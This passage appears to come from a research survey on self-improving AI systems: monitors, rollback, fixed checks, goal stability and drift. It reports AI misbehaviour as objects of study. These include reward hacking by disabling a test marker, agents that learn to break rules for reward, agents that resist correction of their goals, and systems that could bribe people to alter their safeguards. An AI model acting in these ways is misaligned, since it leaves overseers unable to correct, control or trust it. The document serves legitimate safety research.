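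When failures are rare, even an accurate outside monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm in 3% of normal runs. If one run in 100 fails, only about a quarter of the monitor's alarms are genuine. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) recommends using such monitors to decide which runs people should review first, not to replace their review.

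Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes 22 silent failures in a personal-assistant system that had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks. In one, an error page ended up in a model's input, and the model turned it into a report about an invented crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. A person reading the output caught about 70% of the failures. Wu, who runs the system, included only failures that the automated indicators had missed, so the sample can't show how often automated tests work in general.

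For months, 67 of the checks had been running empty commands and reporting no problem. Wu now breaks the system on purpose to see whether each check raises an alarm. The frozen programs in Cao and colleagues' experiment went through much the same test. Both tests rely on a known failure defined outside the checks. A model's reports about its own state need the same kind of calibration.

### Ellen's case against internal control

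Remmelt Ellen has argued that better checks can never be enough for a sufficiently autonomous system. In *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*, Ellen (2025) considers AI that maintains and replaces its own hardware without people, including the mines, factories and power stations it needs, and asks whether anything could control it well enough to prevent it from eventually causing human extinction.

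A controller has to detect what is happening, model it, simulate what will follow, compare the result with some standard, and correct the system. Its signals are a tiny fraction of the physical effects around it, so each step leaves something out. Errors also become harder to define as the system grows. A computer can repair a flipped bit by comparing it with a stored copy. A trained network may behave well until a rare input triggers harmful behavior, and there is no stored copy of what it should have learned. Across a whole industrial system, it may be unclear what counts as an error.

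The system learns by computing new code, but it also changes through selection, because code and hardware whose effects help them to persist become more common. Its controller can predict only what it can compute from its limited model. Ellen concludes that the system can always learn to cause effects that the controller can't predict, and this inequality is the central step in the argument. The controller corrects the harmful effects it detects, so selection favours the ones it misses. A second controller would have the same limits and would need a third to monitor it.

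The detection experiment supports the premise that internal monitoring is incomplete. Codex wrote checks for the mechanisms it knew about, but failures arose elsewhere. The general monitor examined far more but still missed 61% of AppWorld failures, because the changes affected formats, identities and nested data that it didn't record.

But a controller can notice that something has gone wrong without tracking every effect. The outcome rule, which follows one number, missed fewer than 10% of failures in three tasks. Tracking 32 randomly chosen statistics worked about as well, since a failure usually leaves traces in many places. Neither method predicted the changes. Ellen accepts that control has to be sufficient, not complete, but the inequality doesn't establish how much control is sufficient. A reader of the essay raised the same objection, that limits may exist only where they don't matter.

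The experiment has little bearing on irreversible harm. An outcome rule raises an alarm after performance has dropped, which is soon enough to repair a game-playing program or return to an earlier version, but too late if the harm is extinction. Ellen also worries about effects that build up over as much as several centuries, whereas the programs ran for ten episodes at a time and did not change between repairs. The experiment also had no population of competing parts for selection to act on. Readers of the essay questioned whether a single, unthreatened system would evolve at all, and suggested that redundant copies could keep its controller unchanged. Ellen replies that hardware wears out, so even a single system is a changing population of parts.

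The researchers also kept the definition of success fixed. Because Codex couldn't change what counted as a rescue, it could write a check that rescues were still happening. A system that can rewrite its own standards might pass every progress check while no longer doing what people wanted.

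## Stopping and reversing a harmful change

An alarm does not stop the faulty program that triggered it, so a working replacement still has to be written and put into use. An improvement loop can write a correct repair but leave it in the archive while the faulty version keeps running.

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an agent that needs permission for certain actions. Its first version asks the permission service before every such action, which uses a lot of resources. An edit then makes it save each answer and ask again only when the version number on the user's access token changes. The new version passes every test with fewer resources, because at this point permission changes only when that number does.

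Later the service introduces delegated permission, so that one person's permission can depend on someone else's. If the person higher up loses permission, those below lose theirs too, but the numbers on their tokens stay the same, so the edited agent keeps acting on its saved answers. The first version still works because it checks permission every time. The edit was harmless when it was tested and became harmful only when the rules changed.

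### When no version passes

The experiment covers four kinds of task: access to user sessions, writing files inside a permitted folder, tool approvals, and user consent. Each test mixes requests with events such as a withdrawal of permission. The test environment keeps its own record of what the program did, so the program can't hide an unauthorized action by omitting it from the output. The program must also complete the permitted requests, so it can't pass by refusing everything.

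A language model edits the program, usually to make it use fewer resources. In some of the tasks, a full permission check takes 12 units and checking the token's version number takes one, so reusing saved answers is attractive. The model itself never changes, so we have to treat the model and the program together as the self-modifying system here.

Each generation follows the same steps:

1. Pick a parent, which is either the incumbent or the founder (the first version, which was correct).
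2. Have the editor write two new versions of the parent.
3. Test the incumbent and both new versions.
4. If any of them pass, run the best of those, for example the cheapest.
5. If none passes, apply a fallback rule.

| Fallback rule | What runs next | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the incumbent | The program that just failed | A known failure continues |
| Restore the founder | The first version | It may also fail under new rules |
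| Validated rollback | An earlier version that passes the current tests | There may be none, in which case the system pauses |
| Pause | Nothing | Permitted work stops too |

Keeping the incumbent can leave a harmful change in place, even though it seems cautious because the loop makes no change it can't justify. To isolate the effect of this rule, researchers compared it with restoring the founder on 42 programs that had already failed, using the same proposals and test results for both rules. No proposal passed in 6 of the 42 cases with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor, or in 8 of the 42 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Restoring the founder made the program safe again in all 14 of these cases, while keeping the incumbent did so in none.

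Such cases are rare with a good editor. In a follow-up with 198 histories, unsafe programs ran for 346 generations after full testing had begun. In each of those generations, the tests had rejected the running program and both proposals. All but one of the generations came from a single editor, Qwen3 Coder, which kept writing repairs that failed.

The founder was a dependable fallback partly because the researchers had chosen one that always queried the permission service. They also tried a new requirement that every existing program failed, including the founder, so pausing was the only safe option. A pause was usually unnecessary, because the editor wrote a working program within one generation in 23 of 24 histories and within two in the other.

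### Old scores and new rules

Systems that keep an archive of versions often rank them by the scores they earned when they were new. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested how this ranking works after permission rules change, using the selection methods of two systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve (an open-source program for evolving code). They ran 48 histories and introduced the new rules after the eighth edit.

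In 22 of the 48 histories, an unsafe program still ranked first under the old scores at the hundredth edit, even though the archive also contained a correct program. In one case, the top-ranked program dated from the third edit and scored zero on the current tests, while the archive had held a correct program since the ninth edit.

The remedy is a score refresh, in which the system reruns all its stored versions on the current tests, replaces their scores and the feedback sent to the editor, and then continues. The researchers did this after the twentieth edit and compared the results after the sixtieth. The original suite in the table contains the kinds of test the loop uses, including those for the new rules. The independent tests combine events in new ways and never influenced selection.

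| Of 48 histories | Old scores | Refreshed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the original suite | 22 | 0 |
| Unsafe on independent tests | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct on independent tests | 6 | 43 |

One of the three remaining unsafe programs stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. Checking one request updated the number, which made an outdated decision about another request look current. No refresh can catch this if the suite never mixes requests this way. Refreshing also requires someone to know that the rules have changed, and agents' own checks often miss such changes.

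The problem does not appear to be limited to one editing model. All 22 failures came from programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, but on a further task built on Casbin, a real permission library, old scores kept unsafe programs in use in 12 of 24 histories with Sonnet as the editor.

Which program the loop retests also matters. In a separate set of 72 histories, retesting only the parent of the next edit left 22 unsafe programs in use, as many as retesting nothing. Retesting only the program about to run left no unsafe programs in use according to the original test suite, and two according to independent tests. In 123 of the 132 generations where old scores put an unsafe program into use, one of the new proposals passed the current tests, so a repair was usually available.

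For the same reason, going back to the last version that worked isn't enough. Across the 72 histories, the latest version that had passed all the old tests was unsafe under the new rules in 20 cases and failed in other ways in 15.

### Where the next repair starts

A fallback rule protects users while the editor looks for a repair, but it doesn't help the editor find one. The choice of which program to edit can matter more for that. Three editors worked for six generations from the same 42 failed programs, with the same tests and feedback. Fourteen of the 42 histories still ended unsafe when the editors modified the current program, compared with only one when they modified the founder.

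A likely reason is that the founder doesn't contain the faulty shortcut, so the editor can try a new optimization without first finding out what is wrong with the old one. Most of the advantage came from one editor, Qwen3 Coder. Devstral 2 repaired its programs from either starting point, and GPT-5.6 Sol ended with no unsafe programs either way. Sonnet ended with one unsafe program when it edited the current program and none when it edited the founder.

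Editing the founder also gives up earlier gains. Among consent-task histories that began with a correct program, 33% ended safe when every edit was made to the incumbent, compared with 90% when every edit was made to the founder. Nearly the same number had been unsafe at some point (63 and 61 of 72, respectively), so the difference was mainly in how many recovered. But programs edited from the founder cost only 34% less to run than the founder, while those edited from the incumbent cost 62% less, though some of that saving came from skipping necessary checks.

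Validated rollback ended with a correct program in all 288 histories across the four kinds of task. Excluding testing, these programs cost on average 43.5% less to run than the founder. If each version handles only one batch of work before the next replaces it, testing costs more than the edits save. At 100 batches per version, the cost over the whole history, including testing, is about 35% below the founder's.

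These results assume a correct founder, correct tests and rules that people supply. The researchers also tried a similar loop on customer-service conversations and found no evidence that repeated editing made unauthorized actions more common. The failures in the main experiment therefore don't show how often such problems arise elsewhere.

### Undoing what the change has already done

Restoring the old code is enough only if the new code left nothing behind. Suppose an edit raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds. The new setting doesn't include the old value, so the system can undo the edit only if it recorded the 30 beforehand. The system must also record whether a setting existed before each edit, because if none did, undoing the edit means deleting the new setting.

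Sah, Jain and colleagues (*EvoUndo*, 2026) gave a language model 600 tasks that each required it to write a change to the code or settings around an agent, and instructions for undoing that change. They then applied and undid each change in many different starting states. Of the 600 changes, 281 completed the task and could be undone, 122 didn't complete the task, and 197 completed it but failed the undo test. An improvement loop that used only task scores would have accepted all 197.

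When asked to try again, the model failed to undo any of the 197 changes. For most of them, it lacked the commands it needed, such as one that restores the order of a list or the contents of a file. A program with a larger set of commands and access to the correct earlier states could undo 191. The original commands were sufficient for 48 of the changes, and the model undid 38 of these once feedback showed exactly what its attempt had failed to restore. The tests cover only the parts of the agent's state that the researchers modelled.

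A harmful change can also spread before anyone notices it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which tampered benchmark tasks led the self-modifying system Hyperagents to add a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark. Reverting to the previous version would not have helped if that version already had the instruction. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback has to cover everything derived from the bad change, including summaries and stored skills, but a rollback can cover only what someone has found.

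Effects outside the system are even harder to reverse. An agent that pays the wrong person can restore its own memory, but at best it can request a refund. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying irreversible actions before a new version goes into use, putting stricter controls on them, and testing the recovery procedure in advance. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and reversal of outside effects was rarer.

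### What the system must not be able to edit

All these methods rely on parts the system can't alter. If it can overwrite its stored versions, a bad edit can damage the copy that would have replaced it. If it can change the tests, a faulty version can pass, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent raised its score by disabling a marker. If it can change the selection rule, it can go back to ranking by old scores or keep the current version after it has failed, even with perfect tests and a complete archive.

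People can still change these parts while keeping them out of the system's reach. In the experiment, the researchers had to update the permission tests when the permission rules changed. Otherwise, the saved answers would have kept passing the old tests.

The Gödel machine, which may rewrite all its software, relies on proving that a change is useful before making it, instead of on rollback. If one of its axioms is false, it can prove that a harmful change is useful, and by the time the damage appears it may already have deleted the code that could have reversed it.

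*Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) rejects proof as the main safeguard, partly because a system might perfectly optimize a goal that its designers got wrong. Its design stores knowledge in many small pieces, called granules, and learns by adding and deleting them. A new granule starts with very low confidence. At first it may only make predictions, and it influences the system's actions only after those predictions have proved reliable. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Steunebrink, 2017) adds that such changes should be revertible, and describes the resulting evidence of improvement as "backward-looking".

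Some parts of this design stay fixed. The controller that turns knowledge and goals into actions follows a set procedure, and the system can't modify the routines that generate its goals. It also can't delete its drive to keep its knowledge of the world up to date, so it can't choose to stop looking for violations of its constraints. Steunebrink and colleagues concede that careful programming can't rule out every way around such a drive, such as the system altering its own hardware. They want people to test its understanding and values regularly while it is still too weak to resist correction.

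Extending trust gradually would catch many bad changes early, but probably not the permission shortcut. That edit was small and had a perfect record until the rules changed, so a confidence rating based on past success would still have been high at that point, like the old scores in the archive. The rating would fall as failures came in, but only after the system had acted without permission. Also, a deleted granule can be restored only if a copy survives.

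### Who checks the checker

Letting a system improve its tests and recovery procedures too would be useful, but something has to approve each new test. If the system can also edit the approval mechanism, something else has to approve that edit, and so on. Pu and colleagues warn that a system able to revise its own auditing or rollback procedures may undermine the oversight of every later change.

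If a system can rewrite the part that approves its changes, something else has to check that rewrite, and so on. This series of checks has to end with something the system can't rewrite or with people outside it. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, for example, can replace its reviewer only if the new one does better on a fixed set of papers. In a Gödel machine, the current proof searcher approves the next one, but the whole series of approvals depends on the designer's axioms.

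The loop can't improve a fixed part. Clune, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed, handcrafted improvement mechanisms fundamentally limit how fast a system can improve. A fixed part can also be wrong. In the 22 histories that kept an unsafe program, the editors had already written correct programs, but the archive's ranking was at fault and no edit to the programs could change it. Only the researchers could make the archive use the correct programs.

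A fixed test can mislead a loop in the same way, even if nobody tampers with it. Suppose an agent can solve all ten of its test tasks but scores zero because it exceeds the time limit on each. Each edit then makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another that was still too slow. After five edits, the agent's score has risen from zero to five, but it can now solve only five of the tasks, even with unlimited time. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a loop can keep accepting changes like these, and recommends occasional retests with a larger time budget. If the agent couldn't change the test, someone else would have to extend the limit.

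However, the fixed part can be fairly small. In the 72 histories with new permission rules, the loop that retested only the program about to run had an unsafe parent 46 times, yet the original suite never found an unsafe program in use. A system might therefore be allowed to change how it picks parents and writes edits, as long as it can't change the final check on what runs. People would still have to keep that check up to date.

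## Whether goals and standards survive self-modification

People can keep the final check on new versions out of a self-modifying system's reach, but the system's goals could still change in ways nobody thought to test for. The system might also guard its goals so well that people can't correct a mistake in them.

### Why a rational system would protect its goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because it uses its current goals to evaluate the predicted outcome of each possible change. Suppose a system whose goal is to prove theorems considers a rewrite that would change its goal to playing chess. Playing chess would satisfy the new goal, but the system evaluates the rewrite by its current goal and rejects it because it would lead to fewer proofs.

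Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that this argument depends on how the agent values its options. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the policy (its rule for picking actions) or the utility function it will use at the next step. In their example, an agent that gets a reward for winning at chess discovers a bug in the text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value.

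Suppose the agent wins 60% of its games when it tries and 5% when it moves at random, and that a win is worth 1. It can keep its goal or use the bug, after which it would have no reason to prefer one move to another. Three kinds of agent would value these two options differently:

| Agent | Goal it judges by | Policy it expects to play | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
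| Hedonistic | The new one | Either | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Realistic | The present one | The new one | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal, because every future looks perfect by the new one. From then on it only has to make sure that nobody changes the function back, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent overlooks that the change would affect its play, so it is indifferent and might ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse. It calculates

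value of an action = E[ u(result) + γ × V(next policy) ]

Here u is the system's present utility function, and V is how well the next policy would do by that same function. E is the expected value. The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing perfectly, every version it turns itself into also chooses perfectly by the original goal. A perfect chooser wouldn't pick a successor that would do worse in some situation that might come up next, because that would lower the expected value. The same holds when the successor picks its own successor. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. An earlier proof by Bill Hibbard, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain, but the newer theorem holds even if the agent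 breaks ties arbitrarily.

An improvement loop is hedonistic in this sense if it scores each version with a test included in that version. A version with an easier test would then win.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows which of its actions modify it and what effects they will have, that it always picks the best option, and that its goal is an explicit function. Today's language-model agents meet none of these conditions. Their tendencies are spread across weights, prompts and memory, so there is no single function to protect, and an edit meant to save time can change how an agent treats permissions. The theorem also covers only changes to the agent itself. A realistic chess agent might keep its goal but tamper with the chess program to make it report wins.

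### How small errors can grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped the assumption of perfect choice. Their agent may fall short of the best achievable value by up to ε when it starts. At step t, after it has had chances to modify itself, its expected loss from then on can be as large as

min( ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ) )

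The second term is the most reward the agent could get from that point on, if each step gives at most 1. With γ = 0.99, that maximum is 100. If ε is 0.1, the possible loss is about 0.27 after 100 steps and 15 after 500. After about 690 steps, it reaches 100, so the agent could lose everything.

The possible loss grows because the agent discounts the future. At the start, the agent counts a loss 500 steps away at less than 1% of its size, so an agent that tolerates an error of 0.1 can accept a rewrite that loses 15 at that point. But the designers may care about step 500 as much as step 1, and may have added the discount only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. The possible loss grows more slowly when γ is closer to 1.

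Errors of knowledge, by contrast, don't grow over time. If the agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step, then with the same γ it can lose at most 2 of the possible 100. This limit is the same at step 10,000 as at step 1, because the agent has no reason to accept a rewrite that makes it worse at its slightly wrong goal.

A constant limit can still be high. If the agent's predictions are wrong instead, with probabilities off by up to 0.01 at each step, the limit on its loss is 99.5 out of 100. Tětek and colleagues show that this limit is at most twice the true worst case, so such an agent could lose about half of the total.

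These are worst cases, and most agents with small errors would do better. The model also assumes that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time and that nobody can correct it. One result supports keeping the original policy as a fallback. As long as it is still within ε of the best policy, going back to it loses at most ε and may gain far more.

### Keeping a goal but losing the ability to learn

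A system can keep its goal and still damage its ability to learn what the goal requires. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this the utility-learning tension in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. An edit can raise the agent's utility on the data it has while weakening the conditions that make learning from data possible.

In one example, an agent learns to label numbers between −1 and 1 as positive or negative, using the sign of a polynomial. It raises the polynomial's degree by one whenever that improves its utility. A polynomial of degree d can produce any pattern of labels on d + 1 different points, so an agent that has reached degree 19 can fit 20 examples perfectly, even if the labels were assigned by coin flips. Although each increase in degree improved the fit, the final fit does not show whether the agent will label the next number correctly.

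Learning theorists measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Here it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues consider the set of all rules the agent could reach through its own policy for accepting edits. They prove that the standard learning guarantee, near-best results from enough data whatever the data's distribution, still holds if and only if the VC dimension of this whole set stays bounded. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because many simple families can combine into a very flexible one.

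Under one proposal, the agent accepts an edit only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps the agent within a family of rules whose flexibility is capped according to the number of training examples. In the polynomial example, the agent could still switch to a better fitting method, since that changes how it searches and not what it can express, but it would have to stop raising the degree.

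The theorem concerns a guarantee that holds for every fixed distribution from which examples are drawn independently. Large neural networks often learn well without such a guarantee, so an agent that exceeds the cap won't necessarily fail. But *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) points out that human feedback is itself a learning signal, so the result does bear on correction by people. If an agent's edits let it fit each correction as an isolated exception, it may obey every past correction without applying any of them to new cases. Such an agent would be hard to correct even though it never tried to protect its goals.

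### Drift in present systems

Researchers have begun to look for drift in agents that learn from their own experience. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) defines misevolution as self-improvement that departs from what people intended and leads to undesirable or harmful results. In the study, agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and they introduced security weaknesses when they created and reused tools. This happened even in agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time.

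*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) studies how such a change can reinforce itself. A single agent may break a rule, get more reward than it would have by complying, and become more likely to break the rule again. In a group, other agents may copy one that benefits from breaking a rule. In experiments with open and closed models, agents that initially followed their constraints moved quickly towards breaking them, and alignment methods based on reinforcement learning gave only limited protection.

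A self-modifying agent can change its goals without planning to. Suppose a support agent must ask a manager before giving a refund, but skipping this step closes cases sooner and earns better ratings. If the agent saves its best-rated cases as examples, the examples will increasingly show refunds given without permission. The agent's working priorities will have changed, even though its written goals and the rule in its instructions are the same.

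Gong and colleagues call this kind of shift intent drift. Many studies show that one round of training on narrow examples can broadly change a model's behaviour, but the group warns that this doesn't establish that priorities drift over successive updates. To show that, researchers would have to follow one system through many updates and rule out that each version met the same bad influence again. For an agent with fixed weights, one test is to delete the stored memories. If the old behaviour returns, the drift was in the memory and people can remove it there.

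### Measuring drift in text and in values

To control drift during improvement, developers need to measure it. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) combined three safeguards and tested them on 189 tasks, split equally among programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, answered each task, then tried again using a new prompt that included feedback on its answer, for up to 20 cycles. Its weights never changed, so the experiment shows a model revising its answers more than a system modifying itself.

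The first safeguard is a goal drift index, which compares the current answer with the original one:

index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × words + 0.21 × layout + 0.29 × distribution

The index compares the meaning of both answers by turning them into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content) and measuring the angle between them. It also compares how often each word occurs, and features such as length and number of lines. The last part of the index measures how far the recent answers as a group have moved from the early ones. Sahoo and colleagues derived the weight of each part from human judgements of drift on 18 tasks. The process stops if a cycle pushes the index above 0.44.

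Two hypothetical cases show what such an index would register. In the first, a wrong one-line answer becomes a correct twenty-line solution. In the second, advice that a medicine is safe for children becomes advice that it is not safe for them.

| Part of the index | Wrong answer becomes right | "Safe" becomes "not safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Words | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Layout | 0.90 | 0.05 |
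| Distribution | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Weighted total | 0.39 | 0.03 |

The harmless improvement almost triggers the alarm, while reversing the advice barely affects the index, because embeddings often give little weight to a single "not". The index measures how much the text has changed. That can be a sign of changed values, but a model could also reword the same values or express new ones in nearly the same words.

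The constraint checks are closer to what people care about. They test explicit rules, such as requiring a program to be valid code with no hard-coded answers, and the next prompt lists any rule the model broke. Sahoo and colleagues found no violations in programming or mathematics but 170 on the truthfulness tasks, more than half of them fabrications. The average drift index on the truthfulness tasks was 0.354, only slightly above the 0.320 for programming, so the index alone would hardly have revealed the difference.

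The third safeguard estimates the risk of regression, meaning a fall in quality from the best result so far:

risk ≈ Φ( (best − δ − predicted) / σ )

Here δ is the smallest drop that matters, σ is how much quality has varied, and Φ gives the probability that a normally distributed variable falls below a given value. With a best score so far of 0.80, a trend that predicts 0.78 for the next cycle, δ = 0.05 and σ = 0.04, the risk is about 23%. The formula forecasts the score, so a model that steadily improved its score by adopting a bad habit would look very safe.

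Sahoo and colleagues also derive a bound on total drift, but they assume that drift in any cycle is at most a fixed multiple of the change in quality. The bound therefore doesn't cover a system whose values change while its quality score stays the same, which is the case where a bound is most needed.

Quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in programming and from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics, but only from 0.678 to 0.704 in truthfulness. The experiment had no comparison run without the safeguards, so it can't show that they kept drift low. Some figures also conflict, such as the share of tasks that settled on a stable result, which appears as both 27.5% and 91.5%. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index measures distance from the original model, whose values may already be wrong, and that a system designed to evade it might succeed.

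Developers could measure values more directly by giving every version the same dilemmas, such as whether to finish a task on time or stop to ask for permission, and estimating from its choices how much weight it gives each consideration. This would miss values that the dilemmas don't test, but the estimates wouldn't change just because a version worded its answers differently.

### When the standard itself changes

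So far, drift has meant departure from a standard. The problem is harder when a system can revise the standard, because the measure of departure changes too. Koch identifies three difficulties, which he calls viability, the evaluative lock and identity.

Viability is the problem of a system surviving its own changes. A bad edit to a file-search tool spoils some searches, but a bad edit to the procedure for revising tools can also impair the system's ability to notice and repair the damage. Koch lists three precautions: analysing the code without running it, running the change in an isolated copy, and predicting its consequences with a model. All three still need a criterion for a good result.

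Robeyns and colleagues' coding agent can illustrate the evaluative lock. It rates each version of itself by the share of problems solved, cost and speed. Suppose version A solves 60% of problems at $2 and 120 seconds each, which gives a score of 0.65. Version B also solves 60%, but it checks its programs for security holes, which raises the cost to $3 and the time to 150 seconds and lowers the score to 0.60. A proposed new criterion averages the old score with the share of security tests passed. If A passes 40% of those tests and B passes 90%, B scores higher under the new criterion, at 0.75 to A's 0.53 or so.

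The old criterion favors A and the new one favors B. If the system uses the old criterion to decide whether to adopt the new one, it will count the security checks as wasted time and money, whereas if it judges the new criterion by that same criterion, it will approve it. Koch argues that every such decision relies on some standard that stays fixed while the system makes the decision. The system can reconsider that standard later, but only by holding another one fixed.

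He describes three ways a criterion can still change. The environment may alter it without any decision. A person may commit to an experience, such as becoming a parent, knowing that it will change what they value in ways they can't foresee. An artificial system can try the new criterion on a copy and judge the results by its old one. In the coding example, the copy might reveal that version A's programs leak passwords. If the old formula was only a rough measure of usefulness to customers, that evidence counts against the formula, and customers' interests can serve as the fixed standard.

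The third difficulty, identity, is whether the result is still the same system. If only its tools change, people can point to its goals as what stayed the same. Once the goals can change too, something else has to show that it is the same system, such as an unbroken lineage or a commitment that no version may drop. For example, if a hospital has approved version 3 for use, and version 40 has different tools and judges its work by a different criterion, the shared name is a poor reason to extend the approval.

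### Goals about changing goals

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts that goals or safeguards can be made permanently unchangeable in a system at or above human level. He argues that the adaptable parts of such a system would find ways around the fixed ones, and that it could persuade or bribe people to alter what it can't alter itself. He also considers human values too ambiguous and changeable to copy exactly. He proposes giving the system a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals may change.

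One kind of metagoal aims at stability. Write G(t) for the system's goals at time t, and d for a measure of how different two sets of goals are. The system should modify itself so that

d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t−N))

where N is a fixed interval and c is less than 1. Each change must be smaller than the one before. If the first change has size 1 and c is 0.8, the next can't reach 0.8 and the one after that can't reach 0.64, so all the changes together stay below 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. With c = 0.99 the limit would be 100. The rule limits how far the goals can move but not in which direction, and it doesn't limit the first change.

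In a noisy world the system can't obey this rule exactly. Goertzel expects the changes to settle into small fluctuations, and supports this by applying the contraction mapping theorem to the probabilities of the system's states. Under this theorem, repeating a process always leads to the same final point if the process brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor.

The theorem's condition doesn't follow from the metagoal, because the metagoal makes each system's successive goals more alike, not the goals of different systems. If one system's goal is to play chess and another's is to prove theorems, and both follow the metagoal perfectly, each will settle near its own goal and the distance between them will remain. Small fluctuations can also add up. If every change has size 0.1 and a random direction, the goals will typically be about 10 away from where they started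 after 10,000 changes.

Goertzel presents his arguments as sketches and lists seven ways they could fail. The metagoal might be too weak compared with the system's other goals, rare events might cause large jumps, or the measure d might ignore the differences that matter. For example, "protect the patient" and "protect the patient unless it is expensive" are worded similarly but would lead to very different care in a hospital. In his most flexible version, the system may also gradually revise the metagoal and the measure. It could then make a large change count as small by adopting a different measure.

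Moderated goal evolution, another kind of metagoal, lets goals keep changing as long as they change slowly. Goertzel suggests combining it with goal stability, so that a system lets its goals change gradually when it understands its situation well and keeps them stable when it doesn't. Limiting the rate of change gives people time to notice a change, but it isn't enough by itself, since a hundred permitted steps of 0.01 in the same direction add up to 1. Comparing each version with the original, as the drift index does, would reveal the accumulated change.

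### Fixed or revisable goals

The case for fixed goals is that they rule out the worst failures, such as a system swapping its goal for a trivial one. They also let people predict what the system will aim at. According to Tětek and colleagues, a small mistake in a fixed goal does no more damage later than at the start, as long as the system chooses well.

But a mistake in the original goal will also persist. Everitt and colleagues note that if the designers specify the first utility function badly and want to change it, a realistic agent will resist, for the same reason that it refuses to make its goal trivially easy. It may even remove its own ability to learn better values, because, judged by its current goal, that learning would only lead it astray. A fixed goal can also fail to cover situations that arise only once the system has new abilities.

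Whether to fix a goal in place or let the system revise it depends largely on whether the goal or the revision process deserves more confidence. A rule against entering certain files is simple enough to leave unchanged. The goal "write good software" is too complex for that, and a loop that optimized today's version of it for years would probably go wrong.

Designers can also build in a procedure that changes a system's goals without letting the system choose them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) distinguishes changes that an agent's definition prescribes from changes that the agent makes to increase its utility. An agent won't choose to alter its own utility function, and it may have a reason to disable the procedure if it can.

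Daniel Dewey's 2011 proposal avoids this conflict by building uncertainty about the goal into a single, unchanging utility function. Suppose an agent thinks its user is equally likely to want speed or safety, and that satisfying the right wish is worth 1. If it guesses, its expected payoff is 0.5. If it asks first, which lowers the payoff by 0.05, it can expect 0.95. A rewrite that removed its ability to ask would therefore lower its expected payoff by 0.45, and it would refuse. An agent that simply wants speed now, and whose designers plan to switch it to safety later, has an incentive to prevent the switch. The rule that turns the user's answers into goals is still fixed in Dewey's approach, and a mistake in that rule would be as hard to correct as a mistake in any other fixed goal.

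If a system's goals may change, people need to tell justified revisions from drift, which is change that nobody chose. A first step is to record who decided on each change and why. The reason has to be recorded before the change, because models can invent plausible reasons afterwards, as one did for a word that Lindsey had forced on it. Pu and colleagues add that changes to a system's behavioural requirements need authorization and an evaluation of their effects on safety and the people concerned.

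Authorization shows only that somebody chose the change. To judge whether the choice was right, people can apply the old and new standards to the same cases and examine those where the results differ. For the coding agent, these would include programs that pass every functional test but leak passwords. If the people who use the software agree with the new standard about most of these cases, their agreement is a reason to adopt it that doesn't depend on either standard. If the new standard mainly approves work that the system was already producing, such as longer reports in its own style, the change is more likely to be drift. This comparison only works if people can understand the disputed cases, which becomes harder as the system's work moves beyond what they could have done themselves.

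## How capability gains feed later development

People can compare an old standard with a new one only while they understand the work in dispute. How long they can keep up depends on how fast the system improves, and especially on whether each gain makes the next one easier or harder.

The simplest model of this process is

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the system's capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a positive constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures how strongly present capability contributes to further gains. In this model, each doubling of capability takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

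| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

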